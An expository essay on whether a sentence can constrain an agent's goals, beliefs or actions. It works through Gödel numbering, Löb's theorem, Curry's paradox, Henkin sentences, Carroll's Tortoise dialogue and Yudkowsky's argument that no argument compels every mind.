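# Whether a Proposition Can Constrain the Goals or Self-Beliefs of a Goal-Directed Agent

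## What it means for a sentence to force an agent or the world

The question of whether a proposition can constrain an agent arises in philosophy, mathematical logic and decision theory. Can the truth of a sentence, a proof of it, or someone's acceptance of it make an agent want, believe or do something, or make the world be a certain way? Philosophers have mostly asked this about people, for example whether anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must also accept the conclusion. Logicians encountered a version of the question in the twentieth century, when they learned to construct sentences that refer to their own provability. It arose again for researchers designing artificial agents that choose what to do by proving theorems about themselves.

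A sentence is a string in a language, and a proposition is what the string expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" are two sentences that express the same proposition. The difference matters when asking whether a sentence can force anything, because instruments such as microphones can detect only the string, not the proposition.

A goal-directed agent is a system that picks its actions by how well their outcomes score against some standard. This standard is usually a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the action with the higher expected number (the average weighted by probability). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two situations. A person playing a video game stands outside the game and only has to find the button presses that score best. An agent that is part of the world it acts on faces a harder problem, because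 its own choice is a fact about that world and it can reason about that choice as it would about any other fact. A sentence about the world may therefore be about what the agent is about to do.

### Four things that may hold of a sentence

A sentence can be true, it can be provable in some stated system, an agent can believe it, and an agent can act on it, meaning that the agent uses it in choosing what to do. People often confuse these four properties, but nearly any combination of them can occur without the others. Many theorems are provable but have never occurred to anyone. A smoker can believe that cigarettes shorten lives and still light one. A hiker fleeing a forest fire may cross a bridge on the assumption that it will hold, even though she thinks it will probably collapse.

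Provability needs the most care because it is always relative to a formal system. Such a system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine must be able to check whether a given series of formulas is a correct derivation from them. Panu Raatikainen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, points out that provability means little by itself, since any sentence that one system cannot prove can be proved in another, if only by making it an axiom. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so how well a proof supports its conclusion depends on the axioms.

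Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, treats an artificial agent's beliefs as a set of formal sentences that make up its model of the world. An agent in a room full of toy blocks believes that the black box is on the floor if its model contains the sentence on(black box, floor). To believe that it believes this, the agent needs another sentence, which is about the sentence on(black box, floor). Beliefs of this second kind are called self-beliefs, and an agent can get them wrong.

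### Three senses of "force"

"Force" is equally loose. Sometimes it means entailment. If Ann is taller than Ben, then Ben is shorter than Ann, and neither can be true without the other. Entailment is a relation between propositions, so it takes no time, uses no energy, and does not change Ben's height.

Sometimes "force" means cause. A physical system processes a sentence and changes as a result, as when a voice-controlled lock detects its password and opens. The effect depends on the string and the lock's mechanism, so expressing the same proposition in Portuguese would not open the lock.

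"Force" can also mean "rationally require", so that an agent who refused the sentence would be making a mistake. A man who believes that all the shops close on Sundays and that today is Sunday ought to conclude that the shops are closed or give up one of those beliefs, but he may do neither and set off to the shops anyway.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether and how each can fail. Entailment cannot fail, but a mechanism can fail without anyone reasoning badly, as when a lock jams. When a rational requirement fails, somebody is at fault. An argument that a sentence must move an agent can easily shift from one of these senses to another. The old argument for fatalism makes a similar shift. Necessarily, if it is true that you will sneeze tomorrow, then you will sneeze tomorrow. It does not follow that you will necessarily sneeze, because the necessity belongs to the whole conditional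 and the fatalist has moved it to the second half.

### One sentence and two doors

For example, we can consider the sentence "this agent takes the left door" about an agent that faces two doors and can take only one.

Suppose that "the agent takes the left door" is true, but nobody has proved it, believes it or has uttered it. The sentence entails that the agent does not take the right door, but it causes nothing. By a principle that Bolander takes from the logician Alfred Tarski, the sentence is true if and only if the agent takes the left door. This equivalence holds in both directions, so it does not establish a direction of influence. The sentence is true because the agent goes left. It does not prevent the agent from going right, and it would have been false if the agent had done so.

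Suppose someone proves that the agent goes left. The proof has to start from axioms about this agent, such as a full listing of its program and a description of the doors. If the axioms are correct and the rules preserve truth, the agent goes left. But the program constrains the action, and the proof only traces that constraint. If one line of the listing is wrong, a valid proof may conclude that the agent goes left when it actually goes right. A proof that nobody reads has no effect on the agent. A proof can affect the agent if the agent itself finds it, because finding a proof is an event inside the agent, and its program may respond to events of that kind.

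A belief is a state of the agent, so it can have effects, and those effects depend on how the agent works. One agent might treat a belief about its next move as a settled plan and carry it out. Another might treat it as a forecast and go on comparing the doors. Demski and Garrabrant describe a problem for the second agent. A common way to rate an action is to work out what to expect given that one takes it, using conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(B and A) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will go left, the probability of its going right is 0, and the formula gives 0/0 for the right door. The agent then has no rating for that door, not even a bad one. If it went right anyway, its belief would turn out to have been false, but whether the choice was also a mistake seems to depend on what was behind the doors.

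Finally, somebody tells the agent, "You will take the left door." The announcement is a sound, so it can affect an agent that does not believe it, or one that does not know the language but turns towards the speaker. An obliging agent goes left. A contrary agent, programmed to do the opposite of any prediction it is told, goes right, and would have gone left if the speaker had said "right". Nobody can correctly announce this agent's choice to it, though an observer who keeps quiet may predict it correctly. Saying the sentence to the agent can therefore make it false, even if it would have been true had nobody said it.

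### How arithmetic comes to describe itself

The door sentence is about an agent, but harder cases involve sentences about themselves. Logicians study those in arithmetic, where they can define self-reference exactly. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke for the successor, or next number (so 0′ is 1 and 0″ is 2), and signs for addition and multiplication. A few axioms define how these behave: zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, x + 0 = x, and so on. PA also includes induction, which says that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n′ whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number.

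Nothing in that list refers to sentences, so sentences have to be coded as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* has a worked example in which the symbol 0 gets the number 1, the stroke gets 2 and the equals sign gets 5. The code of a string is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, each raised to the number of the corresponding symbol. The symbols in 0 = 0 have the numbers 1, 5 and 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so the coding can be reversed. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which decodes as 0′. Proofs are series of formulas and get numbers as well. "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is then a relation between numbers, and PA can settle whether it holds for any particular pair.

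□A abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* reads it this way, usually with PA as the system. □A does not mean that A is true or that anyone believes it. Whenever PA proves A, it also proves □A, since it can verify the code of the proof. But when PA does not prove A, it may be unable to prove that it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if □A, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves.

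How does a sentence come to be about itself? In English one can simply hand out a name. Kripke, in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference* (2020), lets "Jack" name the sentence "Jack is short" and sees nothing wrong with it. The usual code rules this shortcut out. The numeral for n is a zero with n strokes, so any sentence containing it has more than n symbols, and the code of such a sentence is far larger than n. (Kripke points to non-standard codes that get round this.) Kurt Gödel's solution was to describe the sentence instead of naming it, and the diagonal lemma is the general form of his trick. For any property A that the language of PA can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves

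D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the full construction. Let B(x) mean that the sentence formed by putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x has property A. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code, k. Putting the numeral for k into B(x) gives B(k), which means that the sentence formed by putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k has property A. But the formula with code k is B(x), so the sentence formed is B(k) itself. B(k) is therefore the D we were looking for.

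The lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code is even. In the coding above, the first symbol of any string contributes at least one factor of 2, so every code is even, and the sentence is true and provable in PA. The corresponding sentence for "odd" is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives an English example, "This sentence contains four words", which is false but would be true with "five" in place of "four". The truth of these sentences depends on whether their codes are even or how many words they contain, which self-reference alone does not determine.

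Applying the lemma to the property of being unprovable yields Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G too, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is then true of the ordinary numbers, as Graham Priest explains in Inference (2021). Logicians often describe G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable. Raatikainen would be cautious about this description, because the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

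The door sentence can also be coded this way. A program is a string and has a code, so if the agent is a program with fixed inputs, "this agent takes the left door" becomes an arithmetical sentence about that program's output. Demski and Garrabrant use an example in which the agent's program and the program for its world each refer to the other. If the agent's program halts with the output "left", PA can prove that it does by following the run one step at a time. The door sentence is therefore provable if it is true of such an agent, but the proof only retraces what the program does anyway.

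### Four views

There are four competing views of what a sentence can do to an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, holds that no sentence compels every mind. This position has a precursor in Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, in which a tortoise grants Achilles his premises but keeps declining the conclusion. Paul Boghossian and Christopher Peacocke hold that some sentences bind anyone who understands them. Christine Korsgaard, and Alan Gewirth before her, hold that anyone who acts is already committed to certain principles. The fourth view, that a proof binds an agent built to follow proofs, comes from the work on logic-based agents that Demski and Garrabrant survey. The views differ on whether a sentence's force depends on the make-up of a particular mind or on something every thinker or agent must have, and on what a refusal would show about the one who refuses. They also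 differ on how far the force extends: what a consistent agent can believe about its own reasoning, which beliefs make themselves true, whether a sentence can fix what an agent wants, and whether any of this still holds once the agent can rewrite itself.

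## Whether a self-referential sentence can make something true

There is an old argument that a sentence can make something true. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017, revised by Lionel Shapiro and Jc Beall in June 2026), a friend remarks, "If this very remark is true, then all numbers are prime." A short series of harmless-looking steps leads from the existence of this remark to the conclusion that all numbers are prime. If the reasoning were sound, a remark could make 4 prime, and getting an agent through the left door would be easy by comparison.

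### Curry's paradox

The American logician Haskell Curry published the first modern version in 1942. Let F be any sentence at all, and let C be the sentence "If C is true, then F". Write Tr(C) for "C is true". The argument needs three principles:

- **Truth schema:** a sentence A is true if and only if A. (Tarski's principle about the door sentence was an instance.)
- **Contraction:** from "if A, then if A then B", infer "if A then B".
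- **Modus ponens:** from A and "if A then B", infer B.

It then runs as follows.

1. Tr(C) ↔ (Tr(C) → F). This is the truth schema for C, since C is the conditional on the right.
2. Tr(C) → (Tr(C) → F). This is the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. Tr(C) → F, by contraction from line 2.
4. (Tr(C) → F) → Tr(C). This is the right-to-left half of line 1.
5. Tr(C), by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.
6. F, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 5.

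The argument is the same for any F. Graham Priest's example in Inference is "Julius Caesar was a frog". He adds that the argument would be just as bad for "Julius Caesar was Roman", because even a true claim about Caesar should not be provable this way.

The informal argument depends on contraction, even though the step looks minor. If we suppose that C is true, then the conditional that makes up C holds. Its "if" part is what we supposed, so F follows. We have used the supposition twice, once to get the conditional and once to derive F from it, but contraction lets us write line 3 as though we had used it only once.

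Unlike the Liar ("This sentence is not true"), Curry's paradox does not use the word "not". Some philosophers handle the Liar by changing the logic of negation. Priest accepts that the Liar is both true and false, and uses a logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything else. Peter Geach warned in 1955 that a "queer sort of negation" would not help against Curry's paradox. Nobody can simply accept the conclusion of Curry's argument either, because the same argument can be used to prove any sentence.

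### Löb's theorem beside it

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a formal system proves a sentence that is equivalent, in that system, to the claim that the sentence is provable in it. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, answered that it does. He had at first proved only this case. The journal's referee, who was Henkin according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested the general theorem and pointed out that the same method yields a paradox in ordinary language, which is the argument above.

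The proof rests on the derivability conditions, three facts about provability in Peano arithmetic (PA). Löb took the first two from a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and added the third.

- **D1:** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2:** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3:** PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check the code of a proof. It covers only sentences that PA has proved, so it is not the same as "A → □A", which would mean that every truth is provable. D2 holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B once B is added as the last line. D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of PA.

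Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. To prove it, assume that PA proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → A). PA then proves each of these lines:

1. □A → A, by assumption.
2. L → (□L → A), which is half of the equivalence for L.
3. □(L → (□L → A)), by D1 from line 2.
4. □L → □(□L → A), by D2 and modus ponens from line 3.
5. □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 again.
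6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6. This step includes a contraction, because □L has served twice.
8. □L → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. L, by modus ponens from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence for L.
10. □L, by D1 from line 9.
11. A, by modus ponens from lines 8 and 10.

L is Curry's sentence with "provable" in place of "true". Lines 8 to 11 repeat lines 3 to 6 of Curry's argument, with D1 replacing part of the truth schema. The two arguments differ in how they reach the conditional "if this sentence is provable (or true), then A". For truth, this step needs no further assumption, because the truth schema lets us pass from "C is true" to C itself. For provability, the reasoning gets only as far as line 7, which says that if L is provable, then A is provable. Getting from there to A requires line 1, which PA has only for sentences it can already prove, so Löb's argument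 does not prove every sentence, as Curry's does.

Take the friend's remark again, rebuilt with provability, so that L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then all numbers are prime". Since PA refutes "all numbers are prime", this conditional comes to the same as "L is not provable", which makes L a Gödel sentence. So if PA is consistent, L is unprovable but true, and 4 is still not prime. In arithmetic a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever its "then" part. (nLab's *Löb's theorem* uses the same substitution of a falsehood for A to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which matters later for what an agent can believe about its own reasoning.)

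### The Henkin sentence, the truth-teller and the Gödel sentence

Henkin's sentence H looks like a better candidate for a truth that creates itself. PA proves H ↔ □H, where □H means that H is provable in PA. Because PA proves the right-to-left half, □H → H, it also proves H by Löb's theorem. H may therefore seem to make itself provable.

A Henkin sentence H is provably equivalent to its own provability, but this is a poor explanation of why H is provable, because every theorem of PA has the same property. Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) point out in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics* that by Löb's theorem all Henkin sentences are provable, and hence provably equivalent to one another. Conversely, every theorem of PA counts as a Henkin sentence by this test. For example, PA proves 0 = 0, so by D1 it proves □(0 = 0), and so it proves that the two are equivalent. The same holds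 for 2 + 2 = 4, and nobody would believe that 2 + 2 = 4 is provable because it is equivalent to its own provability.

The result does not hold for every way of expressing provability. Georg Kreisel, who replied to Henkin in 1953, found a Henkin sentence that is refutable. Grabmayr and colleagues give a simpler version, due to Henkin. Let t name the sentence "t differs from t, and t is provable". PA refutes this sentence, because nothing differs from itself. Define "provable*" to mean "different from t, and provable". This definition picks out exactly the provable sentences, since the only sentence it excludes, t, was not provable anyway. But "t is provable*" is the sentence that t names, so it attributes provability* to itself, and PA refutes it. Provable* must fail one of the derivability conditions, or Löb's proof would work for it. The ordinary Henkin sentence is therefore provable because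 ordinary provability in PA satisfies D1 to D3, and self-reference alone is not enough.

The truth-teller is the sentence K, "K is true". If we suppose that K is true, then things are as K describes them, so the supposition is consistent. Supposing that K is false is also consistent. The truth-teller can therefore have either truth value, whereas the Liar can't consistently be true or false. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, calls the Liar's truth value overdetermined and the truth-teller's underdetermined.

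Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth explains why nothing settles whether the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") is true. Holton (2005) describes the theory as a procedure in stages. The first stage sorts sentences that do not contain the word "true", such as "Ice is cold", into true and false. The next sorts sentences whose values depend on those, such as "'Ice is cold' is true". The procedure continues until a round adds nothing new. The truth-teller never gets a value, because it would need to have one already. Kripke calls such sentences, including the Liar, "ungrounded".

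Yablo gives a borderline case in which a person whose other statements are all true declares, "Everything I say is true." Because the declaration covers itself, it too is consistent with either truth value, and Kripke's procedure never assigns it one. Yet most people would call it true. Yablo attributes this to the speaker's other statements. The declaration's truth depends partly on what they are about, such as whether ice is cold, while the truth-teller's depends only on itself. If he is right, facts outside the sentence lead us to call the declaration true.

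The truth-teller fares even worse in arithmetic. PA can define truth for limited classes of sentences, though not for all arithmetical sentences at once. Grabmayr and colleagues note that, for any such class, PA proves every member equivalent to its own truth, including both 0 = 0 and 0 = 1. By contrast, PA proves a sentence equivalent to its own provability only if the sentence is a theorem.

The Gödel sentence G, equivalent to its own unprovability, is unprovable if PA is consistent. All such sentences are provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent. So H correctly describes itself as provable, and G correctly describes itself as unprovable if PA is consistent. Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences*, call a property self-fulfilling for a system if every sentence that, according to that system, attributes the property to itself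 does have it. Provability and unprovability are both self-fulfilling, but no sentence that attributes refutability to itself is refutable, at least in a consistent system.

### Why the Henkin sentence creates no outside fact

The facts involved in H's self-fulfilment are all about derivations. H is equivalent to the claim that some number codes a derivation of H from the axioms, and we can write out that derivation by following Löb's argument. The axioms and rules allowed it before anyone thought of H, just as they allowed proofs of theorems that nobody has stated yet. H is unusual in how we come to know that it has a proof.

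A self-fulfilling property does not guarantee that a sentence is true. Lajevardi and Salehi show this with systems that contain a false axiom. Let E be the statement that PA is inconsistent, and let T be PA with E added as an axiom. If PA is consistent, then E is false, and T is consistent but proves a falsehood. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S equivalent to "E if and only if S is provable in T". Since T proves E, it also proves that S is equivalent to "S is provable in T". This makes S a Henkin sentence for T, so T proves S by Löb's theorem. But E is false and "S is provable in T" is true, so the biconditional is false, and so is S. Proving S in T does not change the arithmetical facts that make it false.

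Adding a claim about the world to a Henkin sentence does not make that claim provable. Suppose we extend PA with a vocabulary and axioms for the room with two doors, and form a sentence J equivalent to "J is provable, and the left door is open". Löb's theorem shows that H is provable, but it does not by itself show that J is. J implies that the left door is open, so the system can prove J only if it can prove that the door is open. Whether it can prove this depends on the axioms about the room, which may be wrong.

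Things are different if something in the room responds to proofs, such as a machine that opens the left door whenever it finds a proof that the door will open. "If this is provable, then it will happen" could then correctly describe a mechanism, and Löb's theorem could apply. The machine would still be what moves the door. The implications for an agent's actions belong under the view that a proof binds an agent built to follow proofs.

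### Where Curry's argument goes wrong

Curry's argument would establish much more if it worked, but everyone needs to reject some step of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the proposals into those that keep ordinary logic but deny that C behaves as line 1 requires, and those that change the logic.

Alfred Tarski's hierarchy of languages belongs to the former group. On his account, no single word "true" applies to all sentences. Each language in the hierarchy has a truth predicate that obeys the truth schema only for sentences of the languages below it. C contains the predicate we want to apply to it, so the schema does not cover C, and the argument stops at line 1. This preserves ordinary logic, but English does not look like a hierarchy, and the friend's remark seemed perfectly intelligible.

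Moh Shaw-Kwei proposed dropping contraction in 1954. The strict way to do this is to limit how many times an argument may use an assumption. Supposing once that C is true then allows only one use of the supposition, so F never follows from it. Hartry Field and others take a milder approach. They let F follow from the supposition, but deny that one may then assert "if C is true, then F". Some of them justify this using impossible worlds. A conditional can then fail at a possible world because at some impossible world its "if" part holds and its "then" part does not.

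David Ripley and, in his more recent work, Beall reject modus ponens instead. They accept "if C is true, then F" and that C is true, but they do not conclude F. This sounds desperate, but Ripley defends it with an account of what a valid inference requires of a thinker. If B follows from A, he holds, it is incoherent to accept A while rejecting B. Even if it is also incoherent to reject A, a thinker can coherently reject B as long as she neither accepts nor rejects A. A valid inference therefore rules out certain combinations of attitudes, which is much weaker than compelling anyone to believe the conclusion.

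More recent work on a variant of the paradox has raised problems for some of these options. The variant uses the sentence "The argument from this sentence to F is valid". A theory of validity should presumably imply that an argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premise according to the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the milder way of dropping contraction. And if the theory implies that an argument is valid, the conclusion should follow from the premise, which counts against the more radical way of dropping modus ponens. In 2023, Brian Porter showed how to build another version, about inferences between inferences, that none of the usual changes of logic blocks.

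There is no agreement on which proposal is best, but none of them lets the friend's remark change any fact about the primes. A logician who wants to keep ordinary arithmetic has a reason to restrict the truth schema rather than the logic, because Löb's proof uses contraction at line 7 and modus ponens throughout.

### Priest's objection

The standard diagnosis is that the fault in Curry's argument lies in the truth schema. Löb's proof uses the same logic and is correct, so the logic can't be at fault.

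Priest thinks the parallel is not as close as this suggests. Logicians who restrict the truth schema hold that some of its instances are not true. But every instance of "if A is provable, then A" is true, provided that the axioms of arithmetic are, even though PA cannot prove most of them. The diagnosis therefore treats a supposedly wrong principle the same way as a correct one that PA cannot fully prove. Priest also argues that to prove something is to establish it, so whatever is provable is true by the meaning of the word. Since an axiom system is meant to capture the truths of its subject, he thinks we should expect some system of arithmetic to prove all these instances. By Löb's theorem, such a system would prove everything. For the system to be useful, Löb's proof must fail in it, presumably at the same step as Curry's, given the parallel.

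Priest offers such systems. They use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, and they read "if A then B" as "not A, or B". If A is both true and false, "not A, or B" holds whatever B is, so modus ponens fails. These arithmetics prove every truth about the ordinary numbers, every instance of "if A is provable, then A", and both G and its negation, without proving every sentence. When Priest wrote in 2021, it was still unknown whether they prove the Henkin sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* record that in 2017 he was undecided between giving up modus ponens and giving up contraction.

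The standard reply accepts Priest's starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic states both that whatever PA proves is true of the numbers and that PA can prove the formal version of this for a given sentence only if it already proves the sentence. These facts don't conflict, because Gödel's first theorem had already shown that a consistent system of this kind leaves some truths unproved, and the instances PA can't prove are further examples. Anyone who trusts PA can add all the instances as new axioms. The resulting stronger system proves, for each sentence, that if PA proves it, it is true. It therefore captures the truths Priest wants to capture, which PA can't do for itself, but Löb's theorem then applies to the stronger system's own notion of provability.

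Priest's appeal to the meaning of "prove" seems weaker to a defender of this reply. □A means that A is derivable from particular axioms, and those axioms may be false. The system T above proves that PA is inconsistent, so "if this is provable, then it is true" has a false instance for T. All the instances are true for PA because its axioms are true. If we instead take "provable" in Priest's informal sense, as "can be established", and accept both that whatever is provable is true and that whatever we have proved is provable, then Curry's argument works again with "provable" in place of "true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as a form of the paradox of the Knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague, and separately John Myhill, published in 1960. Informal provability therefore needs the same kind of treatment as truth, whatever that turns out to be. Priest is right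 that the truth schema and "if provable, then true" fail in different ways, and a diagnosis that doesn't distinguish them is incomplete. But it does not follow that anything is wrong with Löb's theorem, which concerns derivability from stated axioms and does not depend on what it means to establish something.

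## The view that no sentence compels every mind

A reader can follow every line of Löb's proof and still not believe the theorem. She may be tired or stubborn, or suspect a slip she can't locate. This is to be expected if whether a mind accepts a sentence always depends on how that mind works. In that case, neither the truth of a sentence nor a proof of it guarantees that a mind will accept it. Lewis Carroll supplied the oldest argument for this view, perhaps without meaning to, and Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied a more general one.

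### The Tortoise's notebook

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), has Achilles catch up with the Tortoise and sit down on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race, over a course that most people think they can finish in two or three steps. The course is a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
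(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that a reader might refuse to accept Z for either of two reasons. She might grant that Z follows from A and B but doubt A and B. Or she might accept A and B but not the hypothetical "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles concedes that neither reader is yet under any logical necessity to accept Z. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat it as the second kind of reader and to force it, logically, to accept Z.

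Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept the missing hypothetical, which they call C. The Tortoise accepts C as soon as he has written it in his notebook, but it still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical, and they enter "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true" as D. The Tortoise accepts D and asks what would happen if it still refused Z. Achilles replies that Logic would take it by the throat and tell it that it now has no choice. The Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

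The usual lesson is that no premise can replace a rule of inference. One can write modus ponens as a true sentence, "if X, and if X then Y, then Y". But someone who has the premises X and "if X then Y" and draws no conclusion will still draw none after adding this sentence as a third premise. The same holds for formal systems. Without its rules, Peano arithmetic would prove only its axioms, however many truths about inference we added to them.

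Achilles was wrong to concede that a reader who rejects C is under no necessity to accept Z. A and B entail Z whether or not anyone notices, so the Tortoise was making a mistake if it kept A and B and refused Z. Adding C could not help, because if Z follows from A and B, they were enough without C, and if it doesn't, C is false. The Tortoise was rationally required all along to accept Z or give up A or B, but it could acknowledge that requirement in writing again and again without doing either.

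Not everyone reads the dialogue this way. It drew no published response in Carroll's lifetime, and more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution, according to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to a volume about the dialogue. Many scholars doubt that Carroll had a specific purpose in writing it.

In an example that Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote, Saul Kripke described a pupil who, unlike the Tortoise, isn't being difficult on purpose. The pupil willingly believes whatever his teacher tells him, but he does not see that a universal statement implies its instances. He believes that all ravens are black, yet he can't infer that one particular raven, locked away, is black. The teacher then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes that too. But this is itself a universal statement,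 so to apply it to the ravens he would have to infer an instance from it, which he can't do.

This has become known as the adoption problem. Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, quote Romina Padró's formulation, on which nobody can adopt certain basic logical principles, because people who already infer by them don't need to adopt them and people who don't are unable to. Kripke's target was W. V. Quine, who held that we can revise logic much as we revise a scientific theory. The current dispute is largely about whether the example damages Quine's position. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, argue that the problem depends on natural but resistible assumptions. Cohnitz and Nicolai think a Quinean can accept that basic reasoning skills are impossible to adopt.

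However that dispute ends, the pupil has accepted a true sentence about inference and infers no better than before. Repeating the rule might eventually train him to follow it, but the repetition would then be causing the change rather than giving him a premise to reason from.

### Beliefs and dynamics

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Created Already In Motion*, explains the Tortoise's trouble by distinguishing the sentences a mind stores from its "dynamics", the processes that operate on those sentences over time. One dynamic adds Y to the stored beliefs whenever X and "if X then Y" are among them. A rock lacks this dynamic and will not acquire it from any argument.

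One commenter on the essay thought that the regress would start again, because a mind that needs a dynamic to get from X to Y would also need a second one to tell it to run the first. Yudkowsky answered in a note he added to the essay that a dynamic is something that happens in a system, not data that the system has to consult. A stone, for example, falls without needing an instruction to fall.

A sentence can't supply dynamics by itself. A program is a string, and loading one changes what a computer does, but only if the computer is already running something that executes programs. In people, even basic dynamics work only some of the time. Another commenter gives the example of someone who knows that "aqua" is Latin for water but doesn't notice it in "aqueduct".

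Yudkowsky then applies the point to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that there is a toddler on the train tracks, and that if there is, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. If it has the dynamic for modus ponens, it will conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. But it will do nothing unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. Telling it that acting on fuzzle beliefs is itself fuzzle only adds another belief. Even proving to it that minds which act on such beliefs are more fuzzle would help only if it already had a dynamic for replacing its own code with code it believes to be more fuzzle.

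"Fuzzle" stands in for "right" or "good". Kripke's pupil lacked a step between one belief and another. This mind could reason flawlessly and still leave the toddler on the tracks, because the step it lacks is between belief and action.

### The ghost and the grey man

Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues that an AI has no mind separate from its code for an argument to persuade, because "the code is the AI". He thinks people expect a good enough argument to work on every mind because they imagine programming a computer as giving instructions to a servant, who might find them unreasonable and hand them back. They picture a "ghost" behind the code, with a core of good sense that such an argument would reach whatever the code was like. A programmer can write a system that reviews its own code and rejects parts of it, but the programmer has written that review process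 too.

He asks the reader to think of a mind as a physical system in which a transistor outputs +3 volts at the moment the mind assents to an argument. We could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor and a little grey man inside, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. No physical law forbids this. The argument could convince this system too only if something that nobody built appeared and stopped the grey man.

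Minds can differ without any tampering, although the grey man example makes refusal look like sabotage. Suppose two minds each see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, so it gives the next ball a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 of being red. The second arrives at 2/7. Both follow Bayes's rule for updating on evidence, but they had different prior beliefs about the barrel. The second mind's prior could, for example, treat the barrel as if 2 red and 14 white balls had already been drawn, which gives (2 + 4)/(16 + 5) = 6/21 = 2/7.

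More draws would bring these two closer together. After 400 reds and 100 whites, the first would be at about 0.80 and the second at about 0.78. But a third mind might be certain from the start that each ball had been chosen independently, with a 1/4 chance of being red. It would stay at 1/4 after any number of reds, without breaking Bayes's rule. Long runs of evidence therefore bring many minds that start far apart closer to agreement, but not all of them.

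Yudkowsky thinks that removing every assumption from a mind to get past these differences would leave a rock, rather than a neutral judge whom a good argument would have to convince.

### Counting minds and building one

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds, first in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. There are about two to the trillionth power ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, so for any argument, we should expect at least one mind to reject it.

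This does not follow as it stands. Suppose each of N minds independently rejects an argument with probability p. The probability that they all accept it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With N this large, that is practically zero even if p is one in a trillion trillion. But if rejecting the argument is impossible, p is 0 and the probability that they all accept it is 1, however large N is. The size of N therefore matters only if rejection is possible, which is the point at issue.

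A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* objected that a claim can have a trillion chances to be false and still be true, as "all numbers from one to a trillion are positive" is. A less trivial example is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If minds are programs, this result holds for every mind in Yudkowsky's space, although it had two to the trillionth chances to fail. Yudkowsky limits his claim to "almost any kind of logically consistent property", so he has to assume that a mind that rejects the argument is at least consistent.

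The grey man example shows what counting can't, that for any argument there can be a system that does not accept it. If a system M accepts an argument A, we can build a second system that runs M but registers dissent whenever M is about to register assent to A. The second system does not accept A. If no system accepts A, then A already fails to compel every mind. This construction needs no probabilities, and it adds only a description of A and a short instruction to M's specification. The second system resembles the contrary agent at the two doors, which did the opposite of any prediction it was told, but is contrary only about A.

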